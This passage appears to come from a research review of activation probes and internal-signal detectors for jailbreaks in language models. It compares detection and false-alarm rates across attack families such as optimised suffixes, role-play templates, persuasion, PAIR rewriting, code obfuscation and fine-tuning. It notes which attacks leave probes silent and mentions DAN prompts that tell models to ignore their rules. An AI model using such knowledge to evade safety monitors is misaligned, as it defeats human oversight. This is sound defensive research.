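A threshold that gives few false alarms on one set of harmless prompts can give many on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which are counterparts to the benchmark's harmful ones, and 15% of a sample of alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The AUC of 0.93 mentioned above comes from the same JailbreakBench prompts, so a probe can rank prompts well and still raise many false alarms at a threshold chosen on other prompts.

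Tsatsos found that recall can change just as much. At the default threshold, his probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, along with the 29% to 42% of its harmless prompts mentioned earlier. At the threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, they flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because these scored lower than XSTest's harmful ones. Overfitting may have widened the gap. The probes were trained on all of XSTest, and a probe with thousands of weights and only 450 training prompts can give those prompts scores far from the boundary. If the new threshold was set from those scores, it would be too strict for any new prompt.

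In a jailbreak study, false positives and false negatives both change the recognition rate. One way to limit false positives is to keep the probe's weights frozen but set its threshold using wrapped harmless requests. In the constructed example, the researcher would raise the threshold until the probe flagged only 5 of the 100 wrapped harmless requests, then recount how many successful attacks it flagged. The researcher would need a second set of wrapped harmless requests to check that the false-positive rate is about 5%.

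### Twelve kinds of attack at strict thresholds

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. All four use the model's internal signals. One is a linear probe. The others are MTK, which tracks how a prompt's position among harmless and malicious reference prompts changes from layer to layer; GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts; and HiddenDetect, which checks the activations for signs of refusal.

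The twelve attack families included optimised suffixes, translation into Zulu, evolved templates, requests split into parts, jailbreaks collected from the internet, rewriting by another language model and three versions of persuasion. The harmless prompts came from Dolly, OR-Bench and two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. The linear probe was trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts from general datasets, which included none of the attacks used in the test.

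Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. They then repeated the test with thresholds set on ToxicChat, at 5% and at a stricter 1%. For the linear probe, the averages over the twelve families were:

| Model | AUC | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat 5% | Attacks detected, ToxicChat 1% |
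|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On real users' messages, the Dolly threshold gave two to four times as many false alarms as intended, and correcting it lowered the detection rate considerably. For Llama-2, the same probe fired on either 95% or 36% of the attacked prompts, depending only on the threshold. A developer may need the strict threshold because most real traffic is harmless. But if the probe doesn't fire at a threshold that allows 1% false positives, that is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the harm.

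The averages also hide complete failures on particular attacks. One family, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. On Vicuna, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.885 for SAA but detected none of the attacks at the 5% threshold. Both results would occur if every attacked prompt had the same score, higher than 88.5% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. In that case, allowing 12% false positives would raise recall to 100%.

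MTK showed a jump like this on Llama-2, where detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. The SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which may be why their scores are so close together. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version with 850 different requests, and MTK still detected only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the suffixes, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%.

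Not every failure was due to the threshold. On Llama-3, the linear probe's AUC for SAA was 0.586, so it ranked those attacks above harmless prompts only slightly more often than chance. In 11 of the 16 pairings of four detectors with four models, however, at least one attack family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% threshold.

These detection rates include attacks that the models refused, so they are not recognition rates. Tehabsim and colleagues tried automated judges of attack success but found them unreliable. When 40 answers that one judge had marked as harmful were checked manually, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The researchers also did not put harmless requests in the attack templates. An SAA prompt without the suffix still contains its template, so MTK's detection rates above 90% could reflect the template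 as well as the harmful request.

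## Which attacks leave the probe firing

When researchers apply one probe to several kinds of attack, it usually keeps firing on some kinds but misses many prompts from others. The studies are hard to compare because they use different models, token positions and training prompts. Most also report average scores, which do not show how often the probe fires on the prompts that the model obeys. Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring that rate, because they tested their probe only on attacks that had succeeded.

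### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues turned the cosine score described earlier into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers at the last instruction token and flags a prompt when the average is positive. Averaging also avoids the selection bias of picking the best layer.

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmful and harmless averages behind the score from 100 plain requests each. They drew the harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca and XSTest. They tested the detector on the same three chat models. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the detector flagged as harmful.

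| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, optimised suffix, obeyed | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Harmful, persuasion, obeyed | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful, jailbreak template, obeyed | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Harmful, plain, obeyed | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless, plain, refused (XSTest) | 0% | 21.5% | 8.4% |
| Harmless messages from real users (ToxicChat) | 64.7% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

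Zhao and colleagues did not apply any of the three attacks to harmless requests, so the results in the first three rows may partly reflect the text the attacks added. This is a serious concern for Llama 2, whose detector flagged 72.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat and 64.7% of the harmless ones (last row). The detector may have scored perfectly on suffixes and templates only because it flags most text unlike its training prompts.

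The Llama 3 results are more informative because its detector flagged only about a sixth of the harmless ToxicChat messages, compared with 91% of the requests with suffixes and all of those in templates. This makes a general tendency to flag unfamiliar text a less likely explanation, although only testing harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates could rule it out.

The result is stronger for suffixes because of the token position. The last instruction token comes at the end of the suffix, so the attack could have changed the activation there, yet the probe still fired on nearly every prompt in all three models. If harmless requests with suffixes score low, the result would be good evidence that information about the harm survives the attack.

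The templates gave mixed results. Qwen2's detector missed almost half of the wrapped requests that the model obeyed. Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, flagged 91.4% of the same prompts, so the harm was still apparent from the text. However, Qwen2's detector also missed 45% of the plain harmful requests that the model obeyed. The misses on templates may therefore come from a weak detector and not from anything the template did to the model. (As noted earlier, those Sorry-Bench requests may also have been milder.)

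Another test by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the choice of training prompts can matter. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, Qwen2's detector caught 21.5% of the sexual content. After they added a few examples from that category to the harmful average, it caught 94.1%. The model had not changed, so its activations must already have contained the information that the first detector missed.

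#### Why persuasion is hard to interpret

Persuasion was the hardest of the three attacks to detect in Llama 2 and Llama 3. In some cases the harmfulness score was negative, meaning the prompt was closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that persuasion can make a model treat a harmful request as harmless.

In one example, the original request asks for a strategy to hack into a government database and steal sensitive information. The persuasive version proposes a "thought-provoking exercise" about a hypothetical breach, mentions preventive measures and ends by promising that the discussion is only educational. A fair-minded reader might also judge this version less harmful, in which case the probe's lower score could be accurate.

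The final sentence also matters because the probe reads the last instruction token, which here belongs to the promise rather than the request. Reading an earlier token might give a different result. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people to rate the rewritten requests without seeing the originals, then check whether the probe misses the ones they still consider harmful.

Llama Guard 3 flagged even fewer of the persuasion prompts than the probes did. It flagged none of those that worked on Llama 2, 6.8% for Llama 3 and 17.8% for Qwen2. The probes may therefore have picked up signs of harm that the text classifier missed. But Llama Guard also raised fewer false alarms on ToxicChat, at 7.4%, so some of the probes' advantage may come from flagging more prompts of every kind. A fair comparison would set both to the same false-positive rate.

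#### Attacks on the model's weights

An attacker who can retrain a model does not need to disguise the request. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token barely changed.

This result is easier to interpret than the others because the requests are plain, with no wrapper for the probe to react to. It is also less surprising, because the training aimed only to make the compliant answers more likely, and the model can learn to comply without changing how it represents the request. The result may not hold if an attacker trains the model to hide the signal.

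### Role play, rewriting and code

*HARC* compares role play with two attacks that change the request itself. It derives its harmfulness direction from harmful prompts in AdvBench and harmless ones in UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The main comparison uses successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular.

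With the DAN role-play prompts, the harmfulness signal remained but the refusal signal was lost. The harmfulness signal was active from layer 12 to layer 28, as it was for plain harmful requests, so the result does not depend on the choice of layer 27. It agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results for templates on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Like those results, it lacks a control for the framing, because the harmless prompts in the comparison had no role-play frame. DAN prompts often tell the model to ignore its rules, and this alone might raise the harmfulness score.

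PAIR's rewritten prompts showed the opposite pattern. Their harmfulness scores were below zero, but the refusal direction was active. *HARC* attributes the negative scores to wording that resembles educational or safety-minded questions.

The negative scores appear in nearly every layer and are among the strongest in layers 0 to 4. This calls for caution because activations in such early layers depend heavily on their own token, and the rewritten prompts may end differently from AdvBench requests. That difference could lower the score even if the model represents the request's meaning in the same way, but it would not necessarily explain the negative scores in later layers.

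CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, gave harmfulness scores near zero in every layer. The model may not have recognised the request as harmful while reading it. But *HARC* computed the harmfulness direction from requests in ordinary language, so the scores could also be near zero because the model represents harm differently in code. A new probe might find the harm along another direction, but testing this would require harmless requests in the same code format, which *HARC* does not include.

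The findings for role play and code also held for Qwen2.5-7B. The findings for PAIR are less clear. *HARC* reports moderate to high values on both directions for PAIR's prompts in one passage, but negative harmfulness scores for them in both models in another. The evidence that iterative rewriting removes the harmfulness signal is therefore stronger for Llama than for Qwen.

### When the signal returns during the answer

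*HARC* also measured harmfulness while the model was writing its answer. This needed new directions, computed from activations averaged over the answer's first 32 tokens.

A model normally refuses plain harmful requests, so it gives few harmful answers to learn from. *HARC* obtained harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations as the model wrote. The harmfulness direction for answers is the average activation for these harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction for answers is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

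On Llama-3.1-8B, the answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored about as high on harmfulness as the answers to plain harmful requests. For PAIR, the score was below zero at the end of the request but high during the answer. *HARC* measures each kind of prompt at the answer token where its score is highest, so these are peak scores rather than typical ones.

*HARC* reports inconsistent results for CodeAttack. In the main analysis, the model's answers to CodeAttack prompts scored moderately on harmfulness and were distinct from harmless answers. Elsewhere, the paper describes them as grouped with the harmless answers and cites CodeAttack as an attack that the model treats as fully benign throughout. It is therefore unclear how much of the harmfulness signal returns.

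Activations during the answer reflect the text generated so far as well as the prompt. Once the answer contains harmful instructions, the probe can detect harm from those words alone, so a high score at that stage does not show that the model recognised the request as harmful. With PAIR, the prompt is the same at both readings and only the answer is new, so the simplest explanation is that the later reading detects harm in the model's own output.

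Suppose a coded request hides the name of a poison, and the model decodes the name only while writing its answer. A probe applied at the end of the prompt might not fire, but one applied to the answer could fire as soon as the name appears. This later firing would not show that the model understood the request before it started to comply, so it could not explain why the model complied.

Placing the same harmful answer after an unrelated, harmless prompt would test this. An equally high score would mean that the answer's text is enough to produce it, while a lower score would mean that the original request contributes to it. *HARC* does not report this test.

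The distinction matters less to a developer who wants to stop harmful output. A monitor on the answer could catch PAIR even if one on the prompt missed it, although the model would already have written part of the answer. It could also help against forced openings, which don't change a probe's reading at the last prompt token because they come after it.

### Evidence that jailbreaks lower perceived harmfulness

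In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026, first posted in 2024) argue that effective jailbreaks usually reduce how harmful a prompt appears to the model. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Their detailed comparison covers four models that are relatively easy to jailbreak: Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B.

They built well-matched training prompts by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one while keeping as many words as possible. For example, a question about building a bomb became one about building a house. They took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the end of the instruction, in a middle layer of each model, as the harmfulness direction. They then measured the cosine between this direction and each prompt's activations, with and without a jailbreak.

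In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had clearly lower scores than plain requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B, where scores for plain requests rose sharply towards the end of the instruction while scores for jailbroken ones stayed lower. The drop was much smaller in MPT-7B.

The size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Two of the largest drops came from the "distractors" and "poems" jailbreaks. On Vicuna-13B, "poems" succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 97% for the role-play prompt AIM. Qwen1.5-14B showed only a small drop for another role-play prompt, "evil confidant", which succeeded 96% of the time.

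The design of these two jailbreaks may explain why the probe's score drops so much on them. Both hide one harmful question among several harmless tasks. The distractors prompt ends by asking for a chocolate chip cookie recipe, and the poems prompt ends by asking for a haiku about Kant. A probe at the end of the prompt therefore reads an activation that follows a harmless task, and most of the prompt is harmless too. The score could fall even if the model had recognised the harmful question earlier in the prompt.

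#### Changing the activations

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's behaviour. For each jailbreak, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between activations with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted these vectors from the model's activations while it processed prompts that had jailbroken it. They then repeated the test after removing each vector's component along the harmfulness direction. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked.

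| Model | Full jailbreak vector subtracted | Harmfulness part removed first | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In three of the models, removing the harmfulness part made the vectors much less effective, so that part contributed to restoring refusal. What remained still worked better than a random vector, which suggests that the jailbreaks also had other effects in common. In MPT-7B, removing the harmfulness part made almost no difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often suppress the model's representation of harmfulness but also work in other ways.

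### Does the drop reflect harmfulness or refusal?

Zhao and colleagues object to findings like these because readings at the last prompt token mainly track refusal. Ball and colleagues call the position they read the last instruction token, but Zhao and colleagues include the study among those that read the last prompt token. Ball and colleagues' worry that the template's closing tags may encode refusal supports that classification.

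The objection applies to the main comparison because the models refused the vast majority of the plain harmful requests and obeyed all the jailbroken ones, so refusal changed along with the score. The harmfulness direction may also capture refusal as well as harm, because harm and refusal nearly coincide in the prompts used to train it.

The experiments that changed the activations do not show whether Ball and colleagues' direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Removing the direction from a jailbreak vector made that vector worse at restoring refusal, but this would also happen if the direction represented refusal. The same is true of their check on the direction, in which adding it to the activations for harmless questions led models to refuse.

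Ball and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a second harmfulness direction, averaged over every token of the instruction. The scores still fell, although by less in every model except MPT-7B. The second direction may contain less refusal, but the researchers again measured the scores at the end of the instruction, the same disputed position.

Other results suggest that refusal is only part of the explanation. The drop in score that Ball and colleagues found varied widely between jailbreaks that the models had all obeyed, so the score must reflect something besides refusal. In *HARC*, successful PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction at the last prompt token even though the model complied. Kwon's probes at that position also detected harm in ways that refusal alone could not explain.

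The two groups also measure different things. Ball and colleagues report how far the score falls, while Zhao and colleagues report how often it stays above a threshold. A jailbreak can lower a score a lot and still leave it above the threshold, so both findings could be true of the same attack.

Zhao and colleagues therefore show that a drop in the harmfulness score at the last prompt token is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the harm. They tested fewer types of attack than Ball and colleagues, and on different models, so they do not show that the model recognised the harm in Ball and colleagues' jailbreaks. Their persuasion results suggest that some attacks lower the score at the last instruction token too.

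Researchers could narrow the disagreement by putting harmful questions and their harmless counterparts into the same jailbreaks, then comparing the probe's scores at the end of the question and at the end of the prompt. This would be fairly simple because Ball and colleagues already have a harmless counterpart for every harmful question. If the harmful version scored higher at both positions, the harm would still be decodable after the attack. If it scored higher only at the end of the question, the attack would have weakened the signal by the end of the prompt.

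#### A probe direction linked to refusal words

An earlier paper, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also found that jailbreaks move prompts towards the harmless side. The researchers trained probes on safe and harmful prompts and applied them to seven attacks on five language models. The attacks covered five broad types, including optimised suffixes, fixed templates and rewriting by several cooperating models. The paper concludes that jailbreaks deceive the model about whether a prompt is harmful.

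Part of the method suggests that these probes may also have captured refusal. The model uses a matrix to turn its final activation into scores for possible next words, and multiplying the probe's direction by that matrix shows which words the direction makes more or less likely. This produced one set of words associated with agreeing and another associated with refusing.

A direction that represented only the request's harmfulness would not need to point towards words such as those that begin a refusal. He et al. also found that the shift towards the harmless side came with stronger activity in the parts of the model that promote agreement and weaker activity in those that promote refusal. This fits their explanation that the model is deceived, but it would also fit if the probe partly predicts how the model will respond.

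### Combining layers

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports more encouraging results for detection. Across seven open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, probes on the middle layers separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model began to answer.

Liu and colleagues also built a detector called Sentinel, which combines signals from several layers. Its accuracy stayed above 94% under attack, and it missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did. They take this as evidence that features related to harm persist inside a model even when it complies.

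Overall accuracy cannot show which attacks preserve the signal, because strong results on common or easy attacks can hide failures on others. Unlike the recognition rate, it also counts harmless prompts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Some of the test sets, such as I2P and SneakyPrompt, come from research on image generators, so their prompts may differ from requests for harmful advice. Sentinel also has just under 5 million parameters, while a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097, so Sentinel's success would not mean that a single linear probe could do as well.

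Attacks adapted to a system's safeguards can stop a probe from firing at all, so good results on standard attacks do not guarantee that it will work against a determined attacker.

### Results by attack

The table compares the results for each type of attack. Zhao and colleagues' percentages are recognition rates, but Doda's percentages include requests that the model may have refused. None of the studies that tested wrapped or rewritten requests applied the same attacks to harmless requests.

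| Attack | Study and model | Token read | Training prompts | Probe result on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Zhao and colleagues: Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Last instruction token | AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench against Alpaca and XSTest | Fires on 100%, 91% and 100% |
| Jailbreak template | Zhao and colleagues: same models | Last instruction token | Same | Fires on 100%, 100% and 53.5% |
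| Jailbreak template | Doda: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo3-7B | Last prompt token | Plain harmful and harmless requests | Fires on 72%, 87% and 64% |
| Role play (DAN) | *HARC*: Llama-3.1-8B | Last instruction token | AdvBench against UltraChat | Score stays high |
| Persuasion | Zhao and colleagues: Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Last instruction token | As for suffixes | Fires on 41.6%, 65% and 75% |
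| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | *HARC*: Llama-3.1-8B | Last instruction token | AdvBench against UltraChat | Score falls below zero, but is high during the answer |
| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | *HARC*: Llama-3.1-8B | Last instruction token | AdvBench against UltraChat | Score near zero, with an unclear return during the answer |
| Range of jailbreaks, including role play and distractors | Ball and colleagues: Vicuna-7B and 13B, Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B | Probably last prompt token | Harmful questions against harmless rewrites | Average score falls, but much less in MPT-7B |
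| Forced opening | Kwon: Qwen2.5-1.5B and others | Last prompt token | AdvBench against Alpaca | Unchanged, because the attack comes later |

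## Attack styles the probe has not seen

New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a deployed probe will eventually have to classify attacks newer than its training data. A probe trained only on plain requests has no examples of any attack in its training data, so every style is new to it.

A prompt can differ from a probe's training data in its topic, its wrapper or both. Suppose the training prompts are all plain requests, and the harmful ones concern fraud and weapons.

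| Test prompt | Topic | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for help with stalking | New | None |
| Weapons request in a role-play frame | Familiar | New |
| Stalking request in a role-play frame | New | New |

If the probe misses the stalking request in the role-play frame, the new topic or the new wrapper could be responsible, so the researcher also needs recall on prompts with neither change and with each change alone. Suppose the probe catches 95% of plain requests on familiar topics, 80% of plain requests on new topics and 70% of requests on familiar topics in the new wrapper. If the two losses were independent, it would catch about 0.80 × 0.70 / 0.95 = 59% of requests with both changes. A measured rate of 40% would mean that the wrapper reduces recall more when the topic is also new.

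Wang and colleagues' probes missed most plain harmful requests from new datasets. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe classified plain requests well but caught none of the 300 harmful requests in an unfamiliar wrapper.

### Why a random split is too easy

Suppose a researcher applies 10 jailbreak templates to 100 harmful requests and trains a probe on a random 80% of the resulting 1,000 prompts. Each template then supplies about 80 training prompts and 20 test prompts. Each request also appears in ten prompts, so the chance that a test prompt's nine other versions are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. A high test score would show only that the probe works on requests and templates that were in its training data.

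*NeuroBreak* split one pool of attacked prompts into training and validation sets. Unless the split kept the attack templates separate, the probe's peak accuracy was measured on templates it had already seen in training.

Leave-one-attack-family-out testing prevents the overlap:

1. Group the attacks into families that work in similar ways, such as role play or optimised suffixes.
2. Divide the underlying harmful requests, and the harmless prompts, into separate training and test sets.
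3. Remove one attack family completely, including from the data for choosing the layer and the threshold.
4. Train the probe on the remaining families, using only the training requests and training harmless prompts.
5. Apply the removed family to the test requests, and score these prompts together with the test harmless prompts.
6. Repeat for every family, and report each result as well as the average.

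This tests new requests in new wrappers. To test the wrapper alone, the researcher can apply the removed family to the training requests in step 5.

The value of holding out an attack family depends on how the researcher groups attacks into families. If two similar role-play templates count as separate families, removing one leaves a similar one in the training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this kind of test for attacks meant to extract an application's hidden instructions. Its detector, which is not a linear probe, caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from held-out families with no false positives. But the attacks in all four families had the same goal, which may have made them easier to recognise than a new kind of jailbreak.

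Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out a source of prompts instead of a type of attack:

1. Collect several datasets of malicious and harmless prompts.
2. Remove one dataset and train the probe on all the others.
3. Test the probe on the removed dataset.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.
5. Report the result for each dataset and for all the held-out predictions together.

Prompts from a removed dataset differ from the training prompts in author, phrasing and format, and often in topic. The test therefore shows how well a probe works on a new source, but not which of these differences caused a failure. The same attack can also remain in the training data if another dataset contains it.

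### How much ordinary tests overstate performance

Fomin compared leave-one-dataset-out testing with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test sets. The benchmark had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for the hold-out test. Besides harmful requests and jailbreaks, its malicious class includes attempts to extract hidden instructions and *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in emails, documents or tool outputs to hijack a model that reads them.

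| Model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gap in AUC at 0.080 to 0.165 (the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 0.169). The four probes looked equally good in ordinary testing but performed quite differently on new datasets.

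Results also varied widely between datasets. Holding a dataset out of training lowered the Llama probe's accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% in another. When InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in tool outputs, was held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none. Across the jailbreak datasets, the Llama probe detected 71% of held-out prompts at its default threshold and flagged 6.8% of harmless ones.

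One likely cause of the gap is that probes partly learn to identify datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that identifies one of these datasets also gets the label right. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets cannot fully explain it. Fomin also removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, which changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training prompts, changed held-out performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

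The method may account for some of the gap. Each dataset's held-out scores come from a different probe, trained without that dataset. If removing a dataset changes the probe's constant b, that probe's scores are no longer on the same scale as the others, and the combined AUC can fall even if each probe ranks prompts well. On the other hand, Fomin chose the layer for each model by held-out accuracy, which tends to inflate the held-out results.

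### Predicting whether an attack will succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) held out individual attacks, but their probes predicted attack success instead of harm. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. An automated grader marked which attempts succeeded on each of five chat models. The researchers trained probes to predict success from the last prompt token, using equal numbers of successes and failures. Some probes were linear, and the others were small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries.

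On a random split with every attack method in both the training and test sets, the probes that averaged activations over all layers were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than random guessing. The non-linear probes had the same problem. All three types of probe transferred better on Ministral-8B, which the paper describes as having no safety fine-tuning, than on the other models.

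The probes may have done well on the random split by identifying the attack method. Success rates varied greatly between methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the median was 4% and the highest was 40%. Suppose one template succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and another on 10 of 100. A classifier could reach 90% accuracy by predicting success for every prompt that uses the first template and failure for every prompt that uses the second, without using any information about the request. It would have no basis for predicting whether prompts that use a new template would succeed.

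Kirch and colleagues describe transfer as specific to attack families and conclude that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. Their experiment does not fully establish either claim. It held out single methods and did not compare transfer between related and unrelated ones. Different mechanisms could explain the poor transfer, but a probe that had learned to identify attacks would also transfer badly.

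The results are even weaker evidence about whether the models recognised harm. All 300 requests were harmful, and the models could have represented the harm in the same way under every attack while each attack produced compliance through a different mechanism. But if every jailbreak worked by weakening the same harm signal, a probe for that signal should have predicted success on new attacks too. The probes transferred poorly, which is some indirect evidence against such a common mechanism, at least one that these probes could detect.

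### The problem with training on jailbreaks

An obvious way to catch more jailbreaks is to add them to the probe's training data. The same approach works for other unfamiliar inputs. In tests on Google's Gemini by Kramár and colleagues, one type of probe trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of cyberattack requests in very long prompts. After training on long prompts, it missed 1.3%.

The probe may learn the style of the attack, which would make it a poor test of whether the model recognises a harmful request. The earlier worked example applies here too, with a jailbreak wrapper in place of the alarming style. A probe trained on harmful requests in one wrapper and plain harmless requests could flag a harmless request in that wrapper and miss a harmful request in a new wrapper.

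*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) trained classifiers to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones in eight models. The method first compresses each layer's activations into 20 numbers per prompt, so it is not a plain linear probe, but its labels allow the same problem. They show whether a prompt is a jailbreak, and a classifier can fit them using the harmful request, the attack's wording or both.

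The classifiers separated the two groups well, even in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis interpret this as evidence that the models encode adversarial intent early in processing a prompt. Style explains the result at least as well, because most of the jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, and such instructions have a distinctive vocabulary. The classifiers also separated the groups well in base models without safety training. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would need to test harmful requests without a jailbreak and harmless requests inside one.

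The study also used its classifiers to decide which layers a model should skip while processing a prompt. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as stopped, and the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts normally. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and none used optimised suffixes or PAIR's rewriting, so the result does not show that the method works on unfamiliar attacks.

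#### Including harmless prompts in the same format

Researchers can train a probe on attacks without rewarding it for learning the attacks' style if they add harmless prompts in the same format. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested this for prompt injections in six models. Probes had a median AUC of 0.99 in the standard test, but 0.87 when the test compared each attack with a clean counterpart. Probes trained with matched harmless examples had a median of 0.98 in both tests.

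Those medians are for applications that also appeared in the training data. They show that matched examples can correct for a familiar format, but not whether the correction carries over to a new one.

Even with perfect matching, a probe trained inside a jailbreak wrapper tests only whether some direction separates harmful from harmless requests in that wrapper. The original jailbreak test checks whether the direction found on plain requests still separates them. A researcher could use both probes, for example to find out whether the harm in CodeAttack prompts is decodable along a different direction.

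#### Choosing which attacks to include

A probe trained on one type of attack can sometimes detect others. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection defence, trained probes for Qwen3-8B on one of six injection types at a time and tested them on the others. The probes ranked all attacks above all harmless inputs in every combination, though a probe trained on all six types gave the best-calibrated probabilities. The six types may have been similar, since they all insert an instruction into text that the model is processing. Jailbreak styles such as role-play frames and optimised suffixes have less in common.

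Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference data to improve detection of one attack family could reduce detection of others. They replaced some of the malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA, the attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix. They kept the test prompts and the number of reference prompts the same, and reset the threshold each time. A developer who adds a newly discovered jailbreak to the reference data therefore needs to retest the detector on old ones.

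An alternative is to detect when attacks no longer resemble the known ones. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) reduced activations to at most 32 numbers and measured how far each new prompt was from the typical prompt of each known attack. They converted each distance into a p-value, where a small value means the prompt would be unusual for that attack. For example, if 4 of 99 reference prompts from an attack are at least as far from its typical prompt as the new prompt is, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

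One prompt can be unusual by chance, so the main method, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if no known attack fits them well for three consecutive steps. It detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a second method that uses the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%. Adding either method to an existing safeguard increased the share of originally successful jailbreaks caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. The method assumes a stream of attack prompts, and it measures how unfamiliar they are, not how harmful they are. In a recognition study, a similar measure could identify prompts so far from the training data that the probe's failure to flag them is weak evidence about the model.

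### Adding a classification instruction

Another way to improve transfer is to change the text the model processes before the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message. They tested seven versions on three models, holding out one dataset at a time. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, over the nine of their 13 benchmarks that contained malicious prompts.

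| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Make a decision, in ordinary prose | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
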